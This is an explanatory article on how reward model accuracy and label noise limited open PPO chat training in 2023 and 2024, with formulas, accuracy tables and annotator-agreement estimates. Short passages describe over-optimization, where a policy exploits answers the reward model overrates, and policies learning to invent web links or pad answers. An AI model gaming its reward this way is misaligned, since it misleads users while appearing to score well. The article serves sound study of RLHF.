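# Reward model accuracy as a limit on open PPO chat training, 2023 to 2024

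## What does a reward model do in a PPO chat pipeline, and what does its accuracy measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between replies. A good chat reply is hard to capture in a formula, but most people can pick the better of two. A developer collects many such choices, trains a reward model to predict them, and then trains the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The last step usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017.

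Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the template for PPO chat training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Over the next two years, universities, non-profit institutes and companies tried to do the same with openly available base models and preference data. Several of them came to see the reward model as the weak part. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a report from Fudan University, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) named two faults: the data contain wrong and ambiguous choices, and a reward model trained on one kind of answer often scores other kinds badly. These faults could suggest a stronger claim, that the reward model's accuracy limited how good an open PPO-trained chat model could get.

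### Three stages, one prompt

In one example from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. The labeller preferred the answer "What kind of running are you interested in?" to "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and a pre-trained language model learns to imitate those answers token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The resulting SFT model can already hold a conversation. Because it samples its words at random, it gives different answers to the same prompt, some better than others.

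Developers next train a reward model on preference pairs. Labellers compare answers that the SFT model has written, and each comparison gives a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which produces pairs efficiently, since nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model in which the developers replace the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer.

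To learn from pairs, the developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives the question about running 1.2 and the other answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model puts the chance that a labeller picks the question about running at 69%. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

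loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) = −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37

With the scores reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training changes the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss, and each pair's push on the score gap is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the example and 0.69 with the scores reversed. Pairs that the model ranks against their labels therefore have the strongest effect. This is useful when the labels are right, but a wrong label has the strongest effect on a model that had the order right.

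The reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores. A pair of answers scored 101.2 and 100.4 gives the same loss as a pair scored 1.2 and 0.4. Because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores before PPO to make the human-written answers average zero.

In that last stage the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that PPO trains to give better answers. It needs prompts but no further labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

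E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

where x is a prompt, y an answer from the policy and E the average over both. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy is to write an answer than the SFT model was. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the study behind the Tulu 2.5 chat models, set the penalty weight β at 0.05 for most runs. If the policy becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model to write an answer, the log ratio is 10 and the penalty is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.2 would then drop to 0.7, still well above an answer that scores 0.4 and has not changed in probability. At a log ratio of 16, the two would tie. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It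 stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate.

The rest of PPO turns these scores into stable updates. A reward model scores only a finished answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens, so PPO needs a way to estimate how much each token contributed to the score. It therefore trains another network alongside the policy, called the value model, which estimates from an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that followed minus that estimate. If the value model predicted a reward of 0.7 after the opening words and the finished answer scored 1.2, the next words have an advantage of +0.5, and the update makes them more likely. A negative advantage makes them less likely.

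Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, even if an answer scores high by chance. PPO computes the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a set range. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

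PPO learns about human preference only through the reward model's scores. The value model learns from those scores, the advantage is calculated from them, and clipping only limits how far each update moves the policy. The KL penalty can preserve what the SFT model already learned about preference, but it can't add to it. This makes it plausible, even before any measurement, that the reward model's accuracy limits PPO training.

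### Where the pairs came from

Labels are expensive, and open groups mostly relied on a few public datasets. The sizes below are for the versions Ivison and colleagues used.

- HH-RLHF: crowd workers' choices of the more helpful or less harmful of two assistant answers, from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; 158,530 pairs.
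- TL;DR: OpenAI's summarization set, in which hired labellers chose between two summaries of the same Reddit post.
- SHP (Stanford Human Preferences): two replies to the same Reddit post, with the more upvoted one as chosen; 500,000 pairs sampled from its successor SHP-2, which adds the question-and-answer site StackExchange.
- OpenAssistant: conversations that volunteers wrote, with volunteers' rankings of the alternative replies.
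- UltraFeedback: answers from 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small open ones, with GPT-4's scores for several aspects of each; 60,908 pairs.
- Nectar: answers from several models in an order that GPT-4 assigned; 180,099 pairs.
- HelpSteer: human ratings of answers on separate qualities such as helpfulness, which a developer can average to get a chosen and a rejected answer; 9,270 pairs.

"Human feedback" is a loose description, because the labeller in UltraFeedback and Nectar is another language model, and the labellers in SHP are whichever Reddit users happened to read the post.

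### Held-out accuracy and what it leaves out

The usual way to check a reward model is to set aside some pairs of answers before training, then count how often the trained model scores the chosen answer higher. That share is the held-out accuracy, and chance is 50%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy against true quality, so the reward model is right about a pair if it ranks the two answers in the same order as their true quality. Nobody can observe true quality, so in practice labels are used instead, and because some labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

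Measured accuracy also depends on whose labels the developers hold out. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on those in the held-out group. These labellers were paid contractors whom OpenAI had screened and who shared a chat room with the researchers, and public data was rarely collected with as much care.

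Accuracy is easy to measure and compare, but it leaves out much of the information PPO depends on, including the size of the score gap between two answers. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged the models' score gaps for each pair. The average gap was 0.0027 for the two answers about running. It was 9.16 for a request for a singer's home address, where the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps correspond to preferences of 50.07% and 99.99% for the chosen answer, but accuracy counts both pairs equally as correct because both gaps are positive.

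Reward models with the same accuracy can train a policy at very different speeds under PPO. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers the policy is likely to give. When the variance is small, the gradient that updates the policy is close to zero. They prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of minus one third, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum time tenfold. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. The proof assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate. Variances can be compared meaningfully only when the reward models' scores are on a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without making the reward model better.

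Accuracy also counts every wrong pair equally, and two reward models with 70% accuracy can misrank entirely different pairs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which errors harm training. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO generally raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average and lower the probability of the rest. If a reward model misorders two poor answers but scores both below that average, neither gains much probability and the error does little harm. An error that scores a poor answer above a good one, however, can ruin the training run.

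Some reward model mistakes even help. In a simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the mediocre answer started out more probable than the best. Trained on the true rewards, the policy shifted to the mediocre answer and stalled there, but it went straight to the best answer when the mediocre one was wrongly scored at −1. This was a toy policy with a single prompt, so it is limited evidence. But when Shang and colleagues built a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize the harmless kind of mistake, it usually predicted the gains of four small language models better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation never reached 0.4.

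Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion experimentally in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of very good and middling answers. When the reward model only picked among the starting model's own answers, accuracy on pairs of middling and bad answers mattered more. They attribute this to PPO moving the policy toward good answers, which makes the reward model's mistakes on those answers matter more.

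A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed test set, but PPO keeps changing the policy and therefore the answers to be scored. Both answers in the running pair are short questions back to the user. After some hundreds of updates, the policy might answer the same request with a twelve-week plan in bullet points, and accuracy on short questions is weak evidence of how well the reward model will score that plan. Razin and colleagues point out that during PPO the reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts, so accuracy on other material can mislead. If the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

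An obvious fix is to build the test pairs from the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues tried this with answers from PPO's starting model. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the final PPO policy rose only slightly, from 0.61 with the original test pairs to 0.65. This is weak evidence about the fix, because PPO moves the policy away from the starting model's answers.

### Best-of-N and downstream performance

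A more direct check is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the tester keeps the one with the highest score. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from their SFT model and evaluated the top-scoring ones on benchmarks. Every reward model scored the same 16 answers, so any difference in the results came from the scores. Best-of-N requires no training, and it tests the reward model on answers that the SFT model actually produces. Its limitation is that all 16 answers come from the SFT model, whereas PPO can move to answers that the SFT model would almost never produce.

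Developers ultimately care about downstream performance, which is how well the trained policy does on benchmarks or in side-by-side comparisons. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, coding, safety and instruction following. Evaluating a reward model this way requires training a policy with it, and one standard PPO run in that study took 60 hours. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the results are noisy and depend on the choice of algorithm, the policy's architecture, the computing budget and the hyperparameters. If people also judge the final policy, they may approve of the same faults that human labels trained the reward model to score highly.

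A reward model's usefulness also depends on the policy it trains, so the same reward model can work well for one chat model and poorly for another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models and found that scores on it strongly predicted best-of-N results, but that results after RLHF depended partly on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model.

### The ceiling claim in three parts

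"The reward model was the ceiling" packs together three statements, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the rest.

1. Reward models trained on public data had modest held-out accuracy. This is a plain matter of measurement, with the complication that 70% against labels that are often wrong may be close to the best possible score.
2. That accuracy capped the policy. It isn't enough to find an inaccurate reward model next to a mediocre chat model. If accuracy was the cap, putting a more accurate reward model into the same PPO run should give a better policy, and reward models of equal accuracy should give policies of roughly equal quality.
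3. Reward models and preference data moved results more than the implementation of PPO did. Testing this means changing the data or the reward model with PPO held fixed, then changing PPO with the other two held fixed, and comparing the effects on the same benchmarks. Data and reward model also need separate treatment. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the main rival to PPO, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, so if better data improve a DPO model as well, reward model accuracy cannot be the whole reason.

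## How often did reward models trained on public data agree with held-out labels?

Between 2022 and 2024, reward models trained on public preference pairs usually agreed with about 65% to 75% of held-out labels. Bai and colleagues set aside 5% of the HH-RLHF comparisons for testing and trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on the rest. Their largest model scored about 72% on helpfulness, according to the curve they fitted to the results. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) later trained on HH-RLHF with newer base models and got 75%.

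Results on TL;DR were lower. OpenAI built that dataset for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with 57.4% to 67.5% of the labels, depending on the subset of test pairs. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) collects those figures and reports 64.8% for a replication of the same size.

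Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, trained the reward model UltraRM on a combination of public datasets: UltraFeedback, SHP, TL;DR and the helpful part of HH-RLHF. They tested it only on human-labelled pairs. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives an accuracy of 73% to 74% on a held-out split of UltraFeedback's own GPT-4 labels.

Two public datasets lack a clean figure for held-out accuracy. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) came with 19,578 comparisons between answers that were written with the help of a web browser. OpenAI released the comparisons without dividing them into training and test pairs, so Cui and colleagues left out the scores of two reward models trained on them. The volunteers behind *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) also released a small reward model, but Cui and colleagues tested it on other datasets, as did Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) in *Llama 2*,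 Meta's report on its chat models.

| Training pairs | Reward model, year of result | Test pairs | Same collection? | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Anthropic 52B, 2022 | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Yes | about 72% | Bai and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, 2025 | HH-RLHF | Yes | 75.3% and 75.0% | *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* |
| TL;DR | OpenAI 1.3B, 2020 | TL;DR, several slices | Yes | 57.4% to 67.5% | *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* |
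| TL;DR | Replication 1.3B, 2022 | TL;DR | Yes | 64.8% | *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* |
| SHP | SteamSHP-XL 3B, 2023 | SHP | Yes | 75.7% or 51.6% | Touvron and colleagues; Cui and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, SHP, TL;DR, HH-RLHF | UltraRM 13B, 2023 | HH-RLHF helpfulness; TL;DR; SHP | Yes, for part of the training data | 71.0%; 74.0%; 73.7% | Cui and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, SHP, TL;DR, HH-RLHF | UltraRM 13B, 2023 | WebGPT | No | 65.2% | Cui and colleagues |
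| Several public sets, including HH-RLHF and WebGPT | OpenAssistant 0.4B, 2023 | HH-RLHF helpfulness | Yes, for part of the training data | 67.6% | Cui and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | UltraFeedback | Yes | 73% to 74% | *Generative Reward Models* |
| OpenAI's private pairs | InstructGPT 6B, 2022 | The same collection, other labellers | Yes | 69.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Meta's private pairs plus public sets | Llama 2 70B, 2023 | Meta helpfulness; Meta safety | Yes | 63.2%; 64.5% | Touvron and colleagues |

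InstructGPT's reward models, trained on private data, scored about the same as those trained on public data. Meta's scored lower, even though Meta had 1.4 million comparisons of its own, about nine times as many as HH-RLHF contains, and added 1.5 million public ones to the pool it drew on. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the table gives each one's accuracy on its own test set.

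### Why the rows can't be ranked

Meta's helpfulness model agreed with 63.2% of the labels on Meta's own helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on Anthropic's, 75.5% on TL;DR and 80.0% on SHP. Meta had sampled the last three datasets for its training mix. This one model's 17-point range is wider than the gap between most rows of the table. It scored low on Meta's pairs because the pairs were hard, not because it was a bad reward model. GPT-4, which Touvron and colleagues asked to pick the better answer without any special training, agreed with the labels on 58.6% of those pairs.

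Agreement depends mainly on how close the two answers are. Meta's annotators had to choose one answer and then say how much better it was. The helpfulness model agreed with 80.7% of their choices when they called an answer significantly better, 67.5% when they called it better, 60.9% for slightly better and 54.7% for negligibly better or unsure. This model would score 74% on a test set drawn equally from the top two grades and 58% on one drawn equally from the bottom two.

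Anthropic also asked its crowd workers how strong each preference was, but Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest grade. HH-RLHF therefore lacks the kind of pair that lowered Meta's average. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model, which would make the 63% figure too pessimistic.

Good answers are also harder to tell apart than bad ones. When Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that fine differences between good answers take more ability to judge, that the training data contain few such answers, and that two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. As a chat model improves, new pairs of its answers probably become harder to compare, so a reward model's accuracy on them can fall even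 if the reward model itself hasn't got worse.

The reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness data alone were well calibrated: the probabilities implied by their score gaps matched how often they agreed with the labels. A calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence. An accuracy of 72% could come from a model that gives its higher-scored response a probability of 100% in 44% of pairs and 50% in the other 56%, or from one that gives it 72% in every pair.

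Test sets can also differ in how they handle ties. In the WebGPT data, a preference score of zero means that neither answer was better, and OpenAI trained on these pairs with a target probability of 50%. A test set that keeps such pairs needs a rule for scoring them, because neither ranking is right. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) removed the ties from one public dataset before using it. They also compared the wording of paired answers in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and found many more near-identical pairs in HH-RLHF.

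Labels also come from different sources, ranging from Reddit votes to GPT-4's scores. A version of UltraRM that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone agreed with 66.7% of the human labels in the helpful part of HH-RLHF, about four points below the version also trained on human choices. Relabelling a test set makes it a different test. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies from 46% to 80% for commonly used reward models on an HH-RLHF test set that GPT-4 had relabelled.

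Two groups can report very different accuracies for the same model on the same dataset. Touvron and colleagues measured the accuracy of SteamSHP-XL, which comes from the researchers who published SHP, at 75.7% on SHP. Cui and colleagues got 51.6%, barely better than guessing. The two groups' results for OpenAssistant's reward model on SHP were close, at 55.0% and 53.9%, so the test pairs probably don't explain the difference. One group may have given SteamSHP-XL its inputs in a format it hadn't trained on. The 24-point gap is a reason to distrust any ranking that combines results from different papers.

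### What more parameters and more pairs bought

Bai and colleagues summarised their helpfulness results in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The base of the logarithm is not stated. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point and doubling the parameters adds half a point. Going from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, a 4,000-fold increase, adds about six points. With base-10 logarithms, these gains would be less than half as large.

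Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 TL;DR comparisons. Doubling the model size raised agreement with held-out labels by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. At that rate, gaining five points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons, or 1.5 million instead of 64,000, which few open groups could have paid for.

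Neither rule holds reliably on other data. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on TL;DR, accuracy seemed to jump somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters instead of rising smoothly. They wondered whether the jump was related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries.

How soon the gains flatten also depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing shares of four public datasets. The models reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, but needed at least half of SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The larger models gained least from each doubling of the data.

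That 95% makes the flattening look more complete than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model ends at 70% accuracy, 95% of that is 66.5%, or 16.5 of the 20 points it gained over guessing. The remaining three quarters or more of the data, tens of thousands of labels, would have added the other 3.5 points, about a sixth of the gain.

The number of pairs can also exaggerate how much data there is, because 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts. Each answer in an InstructGPT ranking could appear in as many as eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs together, a reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. It did much better on validation data when they put all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step.

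Touvron and colleagues at Meta, who had far more data, report that accuracy was still rising with the last batches of comparisons, and that larger reward models did better on the same amount of data. Accuracy likely kept rising because Meta collected new pairs every week from its latest chat models, whereas additional data from HH-RLHF is mostly similar to what the reward model has already seen.

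### Newer base models and smaller datasets

Accuracy on HH-RLHF has changed only a little since the 2023 and 2024 figures. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 75.3% after about a day of training on two graphics processors. That is about three points above Anthropic's 2022 result of 72%, with less than a sixth of the parameters. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure covers only the helpfulness pairs. The same training method gave 78.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, so switching datasets made as much difference as three years of improvement in base models.

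Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024) used fewer pairs and checked them more carefully. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how its preference labels were collected. The contractor was to have three to five people judge each pair. The researchers averaged the three judgements closest to one another, and discarded the pair if those three were too far apart or their average rounded to no preference. This left 7,118 pairs, less than a twentieth as many as in HH-RLHF.

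They kept only 352 of those pairs for validation, which leaves a margin of error of about four points either way at 80% accuracy. They instead compared reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark of nearly 3,000 pairs. Its scores measure how well a reward model handles pairs from other sources, so they aren't directly comparable to the held-out accuracies above.

Training on HelpSteer2 greatly improved accuracy on the benchmark's hardest chat questions, where a reward model must tell a great answer from a merely good one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that reward models built on Llama 3 70B scored 60% or less on these questions after training on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or the first HelpSteer, and more than 80% after training on HelpSteer2. Since the base model was the same, most of the difference should come from the data.

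The strength of each preference also proved useful. The loss from the previous section treats a narrow choice and an obvious one alike. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by a strength m of 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m · log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the base, a newer way of using preference strength in training raised the overall benchmark score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Meta's older method, which requires a wider score gap for stronger preferences, left it at 91.5%. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings and adding a final extrapolation step raised the score to 94.1%, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024.

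Much of that performance came from the base model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 84.0% on the same benchmark before any reward training. Training it on the 6,766 pairs with the ordinary loss added 7.5 points.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues tested the base model's contribution more directly in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). They trained 40 chat models, the largest with about 10 billion parameters, on the HelpSteer2 data and compared them on the same benchmark. In each size class, the best model beat the usual choice, a Llama 3 model, by 3% to 14% in relative terms. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently well.

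Accuracy also depended on how a model had been trained before reward training. A reward model built on the plain pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9%. Starting from a version with supervised fine-tuning raised that to 84.2%, a larger gain than most changes of model family produced. Further alignment training after that stage lowered the score by 3% to 5%. Open groups in 2023 had weaker base models, which probably explain some of the modest accuracy of that time, rather than the labels.

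Reward models could score high on benchmarks and still often disagree with people when two answers were similar. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, trained on HelpSteer2, scored 92.0% on RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that it scored 57.5% on a set of human preferences between similar answers. InternLM2-7B-Reward, with about a fiftieth of the parameters, scored 61.0% on the same set.

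## How far do wrong labels limit a reward model?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that their crowd workers' choices in HH-RLHF matched those of Anthropic researchers only about 63% of the time.

With this much disagreement, many training and test labels may be wrong. The flip rate is the share of labels that are wrong. Even a perfect judge could score at most one minus the flip rate, a maximum called the label ceiling.

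### From agreement to a ceiling

Nobody can observe the flip rate directly, but agreement between annotators gives an estimate. Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that each annotator independently picks the worse one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 · agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 72.6% implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, which limits a reward model's measured accuracy to about 84%. Agreement of 63% implies that about 25% are wrong, which lowers the limit to about 75%. On the second estimate, Anthropic's 72% held-out accuracy on helpfulness was already close to the maximum.

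Other groups' annotators agreed about as often. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 69.0% of pairs when judging only helpfulness and 66.5% when judging only safety, but only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. The students who labelled pairs for *RMB* (2024), a reward model benchmark, agreed on 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

| Annotators | Agreement | Implied e | Label ceiling |
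|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers | 63% | 25% | 75% |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 72.6% | 16% | 84% |
| InstructGPT, held-out labellers | 77.3% | 13% | 87% |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.7% | 26% | 74% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | 69.0% | 19% | 81% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | 66.5% | 21% | 79% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | 70% | 18% | 82% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | 86% | 8% | 92% |

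Some studies measure agreement in ways that don't fit the formula. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the first paper on the Tulu models, reports 72% agreement on 119 examples, counting half a point whenever one of the two annotators called a tie. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements per pair and reports an average leave-one-out agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of instruction.

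The ceilings in the table are rough. Anthropic's 63% comes from about 320 pairs, so sampling error alone could put e anywhere from 20% to 30%. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The formula also gives both annotators the same error rate, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a crowd worker. If the researchers never erred, the crowd workers would have been wrong on 37% of the pairs, and the ceiling would drop to 63%.

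Annotators' errors aren't always independent, either. Bai and colleagues didn't expect crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two workers who both skip the check make the same mistake, and the formula counts this as agreement. If all annotators got the same 10% of pairs wrong and erred independently on the rest, agreement of 72.6% would mean that 27% of the labels are wrong, rather than the 16% implied by fully independent errors.

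Errors also cluster on close pairs. In the extreme case, annotators are always right on some pairs and guess at random on the others. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean they guess on 55% of pairs. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the flip rate is again 27%, and the ceiling equals the agreement rate of 72.6%. As long as errors are independent and annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, the true ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the formula's result.

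With labels from OpenAI's labellers, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach is between 73% and 84%, depending on how unevenly the labellers' errors were spread. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, so they may have had about twelve points left to gain or almost none.

### What a measured 70% means

Wrong test labels also lower the scores of imperfect reward models. A reward model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so a model with true accuracy p scores

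measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 25% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 90%. If 16% are wrong, it means about 80%. Whether the error rate is 20% or 30% can't be determined from Anthropic's sample, so a measured 70% on HH-RLHF could correspond to a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 100%.

Wrong test labels also shrink the measured gap between good and bad reward models. If 25% of the labels are wrong, two models whose true accuracies differ by ten points differ by only five points on the test.

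This correction works only if the reward model's mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes. A reward model trained on the same workers' choices can learn to make the same mistakes. If it agrees with 70% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is still 70%, but with e at 25% its true accuracy is only 60%. The same test result could therefore come from a very good reward model or a poor one.

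Anthropic's 320 pairs give a hint about which is closer to the truth. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. If the researchers' choices are the better guide, the model had averaged out some of the errors in its training labels. But it agreed even more often with the crowd workers, as expected of a model trained to predict their choices, so it may have learned some of their errors too.

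### Random flips and systematic errors

Random flips in the training data shrink the score gap between two answers without reversing it. Suppose that 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and that a quarter of the labels then flip at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

If 25% of labels are flipped at random, a reward model with enough data learns a 90% preference as 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this shrinks the score gap between the two responses from 2.20 to 0.85. The preferred response still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

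Wrong labels shrink the reward gap most when the preference is strong. At a 25% flip rate, a 60% preference becomes 55%, which halves the gap from 0.41 to 0.20. A 99% preference becomes 74.5%, and the gap drops from 4.60 to 1.07. At this flip rate, no single pair can support a gap above 1.10, however strong the preference.

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so this shrinkage doesn't affect it. PPO, however, subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. At a β of 0.05, a gap of 2.20 offsets the penalty on a log ratio of 44 between the policy and the SFT model, but a gap of 0.85 offsets the penalty on a log ratio of only 17. The policy therefore stays closer to the SFT model. Lowering β can compensate only partly, because strong and weak preferences shrink by different amounts.

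Real datasets are also finite, and flips make each label less informative. For close preferences, a reward model needs about four times as many pairs at a 25% flip rate as it would with clean labels to learn the gap between two responses equally reliably. By that estimate, the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF are about as informative as 40,000 clean ones.

Systematic errors do more damage because they teach the reward model to rank worse answers higher. If 60% of labellers prefer an answer with an invented web link to a better answer without one, the reward model learns to score the worse answer 0.41 higher. More labels of the same kind only make that result more certain, and PPO then trains the policy to invent links.

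Bai and colleagues saw similar mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In its three most confident errors, their reward model scored a thorough-sounding but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. Wrong labels may not be the only cause, because a researcher wrote the misleading answer in the worst case, and the reward model had trained only on answers written by models.

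Labels that favour longer answers are harder to judge. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that its crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. This isn't necessarily an error, since longer answers often contain more useful detail. But a reward model that learns to favour length itself will reward padding. When Dubois and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, the average length rose from 278 characters to 570.

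### Experiments with a known flip rate

Experimenters can avoid the uncertainty about real labels by adding errors themselves. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summarization with TL;DR and for dialogue with Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and defined its ranking of any two answers as correct.

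They then sampled eight answers per prompt from a T5 language model with 770 million parameters, grouped the answers into four pairs and labelled the pairs with the gold model. They corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels in one of three ways:

- Random noise flips every label with the same probability, like a slip of the hand.
- Stochastic noise makes a flip likelier when the two gold scores are close, like a labeller who struggles with fine differences.
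- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before the comparison, like an inaccurate reward model.

They trained the T5 model on the corrupted pairs and measured how often the gold model scored its answers above those of the SFT model. Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the SFT model at a flip rate of 45%, and did worse than it only when the labels were fully random. If real flip rates are between 16% and 25%, open preference data is in the range where added noise did only modest harm.

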